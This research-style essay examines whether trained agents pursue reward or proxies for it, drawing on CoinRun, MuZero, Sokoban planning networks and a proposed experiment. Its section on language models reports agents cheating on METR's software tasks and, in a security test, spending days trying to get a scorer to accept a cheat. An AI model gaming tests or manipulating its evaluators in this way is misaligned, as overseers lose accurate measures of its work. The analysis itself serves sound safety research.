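Langosco and colleagues trained their agents with a model-free method, in which a policy network picks each action directly and a second network, the critic, estimates future reward. The critic helps train the policy but is not used after training. MuZero uses its value estimates every time it searches, so planners like it might fail differently from these agents.

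Ambiguity in the training data would carry over to the learned value estimates, as in the example of the maze with red doors. In CoinRun, the critic seems to have learned to value the wall instead of the coin. Langosco and colleagues showed it 950 images from different parts of the levels, with and without a coin. It gave much higher values to images from the end of a level, and the coin made no discernible difference. A search that relied on such estimates would not favor a detour to a coin halfway through the level.

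The policy had learned a habit of moving right, which differed even from the critic's mistaken goal. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic gave its highest values just before the wall, but the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. Search should reduce this mismatch between policy and critic, because a planner compares the value of stopping at the wall with the value of going on. It wouldn't remove the mismatch completely, since Hamrick and colleagues found that trained MuZero agents mostly performed well by following their policy networks without search.

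Search might also correct goals that an agent acquires as a means to an end. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the agent collected keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned reward. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was valuable. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, though it could use only half of them. A planner that correctly predicted the reward for opening a chest, and that one key would open it, could find by searching a few steps ahead that a spare key gained nothing. It would still collect spare keys if the chests lay beyond the reach of its search and its value network overrated keys.

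A planner would also be easier to diagnose. MuZero's designers could give its model a scene with a coin in the middle of the level and read off the predicted reward, a prediction that a model-free agent doesn't make.

### MuZero on unseen levels

CoinRun is one of the 16 Procgen games on which Anand and colleagues tested MuZero. On a scale from 0 (lowest possible score) to 1 (highest), MuZero averaged 0.50 across the 16 games on levels it had never seen, while a model-free agent with the same network design averaged 0.36. The model-free agent reached 0.45 when it also learned a MuZero-style model but did not plan with it, so roughly two thirds of MuZero's advantage came from learning the model and the rest from planning. Training the model to predict its own future hidden states raised MuZero's average to 0.64, but adding training objectives of this kind barely helped when there were only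 ten training levels.

MuZero performed well on the unseen levels, but these results don't show what it was pursuing. The levels had new layouts and backgrounds, but the rewards worked the same way. In ordinary CoinRun levels, an agent that only runs right scores as well as one that pursues the coin.

Anand and colleagues' robot-arm experiments changed the rewards. After training on 45 tasks, MuZero succeeded in 77.2 per cent of attempts at those tasks but, without further training, in only 17.7 per cent at new ones, compared with 10.8 per cent for the model-free agent. This isn't a clean test of goals, because an agent can hardly be expected to pursue rewards it has never received. One explanation Anand and colleagues offer is that the model learns from the training rewards, so it may over-represent the features that mattered for those tasks. The wall in CoinRun might be such a feature.

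Nobody appears to have published a moved-coin test of MuZero, Dreamer or a similar planning agent. *AnyGoal* (2026), a related benchmark for world models, tests whether a model can predict what follows when an agent with a new goal combines familiar states and actions in unfamiliar ways. This was difficult for a diverse set of models, even when the training data covered the relevant states and actions separately. But the benchmark measures prediction accuracy, not the goals of an agent that plans with those predictions.

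The test would need few new tools. *Investigating the role of model-based learning in exploration and transfer* (2023) pairs MuZero with a model-free agent that shares its architecture, so researchers can move parts of one trained network into the other. They could train both agents with the coin always at the wall, then move the coin and compare how often each agent goes out of its way to get it. They could also vary the number of simulations and check MuZero's predicted rewards. If the model predicted 10 points for a coin halfway along but MuZero ran past it, the fault would lie in the policy prior or the limited search, and more simulations should help. They would not help if the model predicted the points for the wall instead.

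### Plans inside trained networks

A network may also learn to plan even if programmers don't give it a search algorithm. The best evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a recurrent network that runs its layers three times before each move. It has no explicit world model and no search, yet networks of this type outperform MuZero at Sokoban. Bush and colleagues trained probes to read, from the network's activations at each square of the board, the direction from which the agent would next enter the square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it.

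Together, these readings formed plans. The network extended routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and abandoned routes that turned out to be blocked. The plans improved if the agent stood still for a few steps before acting. To test whether the plans controlled behaviour, Bush and colleagues altered the network's activations to represent a longer route than the agent would have chosen. Altering the last layer made the agent walk the longer route in 98.8 per cent of cases and push a box along the longer route in 80.6 per cent, compared with 27.8 and 4.1 per cent for random alterations of the same size.

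In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that a similar network contained a plan that predicted the agent's actions about 50 steps ahead. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how the network builds this plan. Groups of activations, which they call path channels, each represent movement in one direction. Strong activation at a square means a box or the agent will leave the square in that direction. The network's weights extend these activations from one square to the next, and obstacles produce negative activations that spread back along a route and erase it.

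This made it possible to compare the network's plans with the reward that trained it. The reward included a penalty of 0.1 for every step, so taking a route that is ten steps longer to the same target earns one point less. But the activations don't become weaker on longer routes. The network usually takes the shorter route because its plans grow only a few squares at a time, and the shorter one tends to connect first. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

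They conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer whose values differ harmlessly from the training reward. The evidence for an internal search is strong. It is less clear that the search has an objective in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, because the network's preference for short routes comes from how the search works, not from scoring routes by length. This makes little difference in ordinary puzzles, but in a puzzle built to exploit it, the preference can conflict with the training reward.

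The agent plans to get boxes onto the targets on the board. Turner's account of reward would predict this, but the Sokoban results can't distinguish it from the alternative, because boxes reach targets exactly when the agent earns its main rewards. Bush and colleagues also say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. The results don't show that MuZero has a second, learned search, but they make one more plausible than it was when Hubinger and colleagues wrote.

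### Language models and the scorer

Reinforcement learning trains language models on far more varied tasks than it does any game-playing agent, and programs score many of those tasks. These models are therefore a better test of whether broad training produces agents that seek reward.

In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. It detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic setup. METR normally reports the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete, but the cheating was frequent enough to make this result hard to interpret. The figure was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*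 (2026).

A more serious case followed in July, when a large group of OpenAI's agents worked together for days on an attack against another company during a security test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that they seemed motivated mainly by understanding how the test was scored. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, wrote that within four hours the agents had found a general way to cheat, and that they then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it.

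This looks a lot like what Cohen predicted of an advanced agent. The agents treated the scorer as part of the world, investigated how it worked and tried to influence it. If training on many tasks had taught them to pursue reward itself, they would have a reason to do this. The behaviour also persisted for days on an unfamiliar problem, which is hard to explain as a narrow reflex like running to the right.

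However, a high score in a test is not a reward, because a test of this kind doesn't normally update the model's parameters. An agent that cared only about reward and knew it was in a test would gain nothing from cheating. It might cheat anyway if it couldn't tell a test from training, or if it thought the score would affect its later training. A simpler explanation is that the model nearly always satisfied an automatic check just before it received reward in training, so training strengthened whatever helped it satisfy checks, including finding out how they worked. Satisfying checks would then be a proxy for reward, as the wall was a proxy for the coin.

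A third explanation, which requires even fewer assumptions, is that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and influencing the evaluator had become a useful way to do so. A reader suggested this in reply to a post by one of the investigators, republished from the blog Planned Obsolescence. But this explanation fits poorly with agents that already had a way to cheat and kept working to get the cheat accepted, unless "completing the task" just means getting the scorer to mark it complete.

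Most plausibly, these agents plan competently to pass whatever check they face. That goal is closer to AIXI's than anything the CoinRun agents pursued, and it could lead to much of the same behaviour. But agents with that goal would behave differently from AIXI if passing the check stopped bringing reward. The evidence is also limited. Three investigators worked at OpenAI for a total of six days, and OpenAI reviewed and approved METR's June post before publication.

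### Separating reward from habit

A commenter under *The AIXI perspective on AI safety* proposed using AIXI as a baseline to ask when, and how closely, trained agents behave like it. An experiment could test this by changing the source of reward while leaving the check in place.

Researchers would train agents on many small, harmless tasks in a sealed environment. A program would check each answer, and the agent would see its reward as a number. Then, in a new set of tasks, the program would still report passes and failures, but the reward would depend on something else, such as the colour of a marker that the agent leaves behind. The agent should learn of the change from the rewards rather than from a written announcement, which a language model might obey just because it tends to follow instructions.

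An agent that pursues reward should respond to the stakes as well as the evidence. Suppose that passing the check earns 1 under the old rule and 0 under the new one, while leaving the right marker earns 0 under the old rule and 3 under the new one. If the agent gives the new rule a probability of $p$, switching is worthwhile when

$$3p > 1 - p,$$

which means that $p$ is above 1/4. If the marker earns 9, the threshold falls to 1/10. An agent that had only learned to satisfy checks would have no reason to switch earlier when the marker was worth more.

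The researchers would also have to rule out the possibility that the agent had lost competence. They could ask it to predict the reward for each action, and train a copy a little further on the new tasks. If the agent predicted the rewards correctly and the copy learned quickly, but the original kept trying to pass the check, then the original understood the change and was pursuing something other than reward. Some tasks should also have a faulty check that rejects correct answers, to identify agents that aim to do the task properly.

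The most informative step would be to repeat the experiment with increasingly varied training, using agents that see their rewards and learn from them. Once trained, MuZero does neither, so it would have to be modified to take part. If Wyeth is right that broad training leads to the pursuit of reward, agents with more varied training should need less evidence to switch from satisfying checks to pursuing reward. If varied training only makes the habit of satisfying checks more general, they should keep satisfying checks that no longer bring reward.
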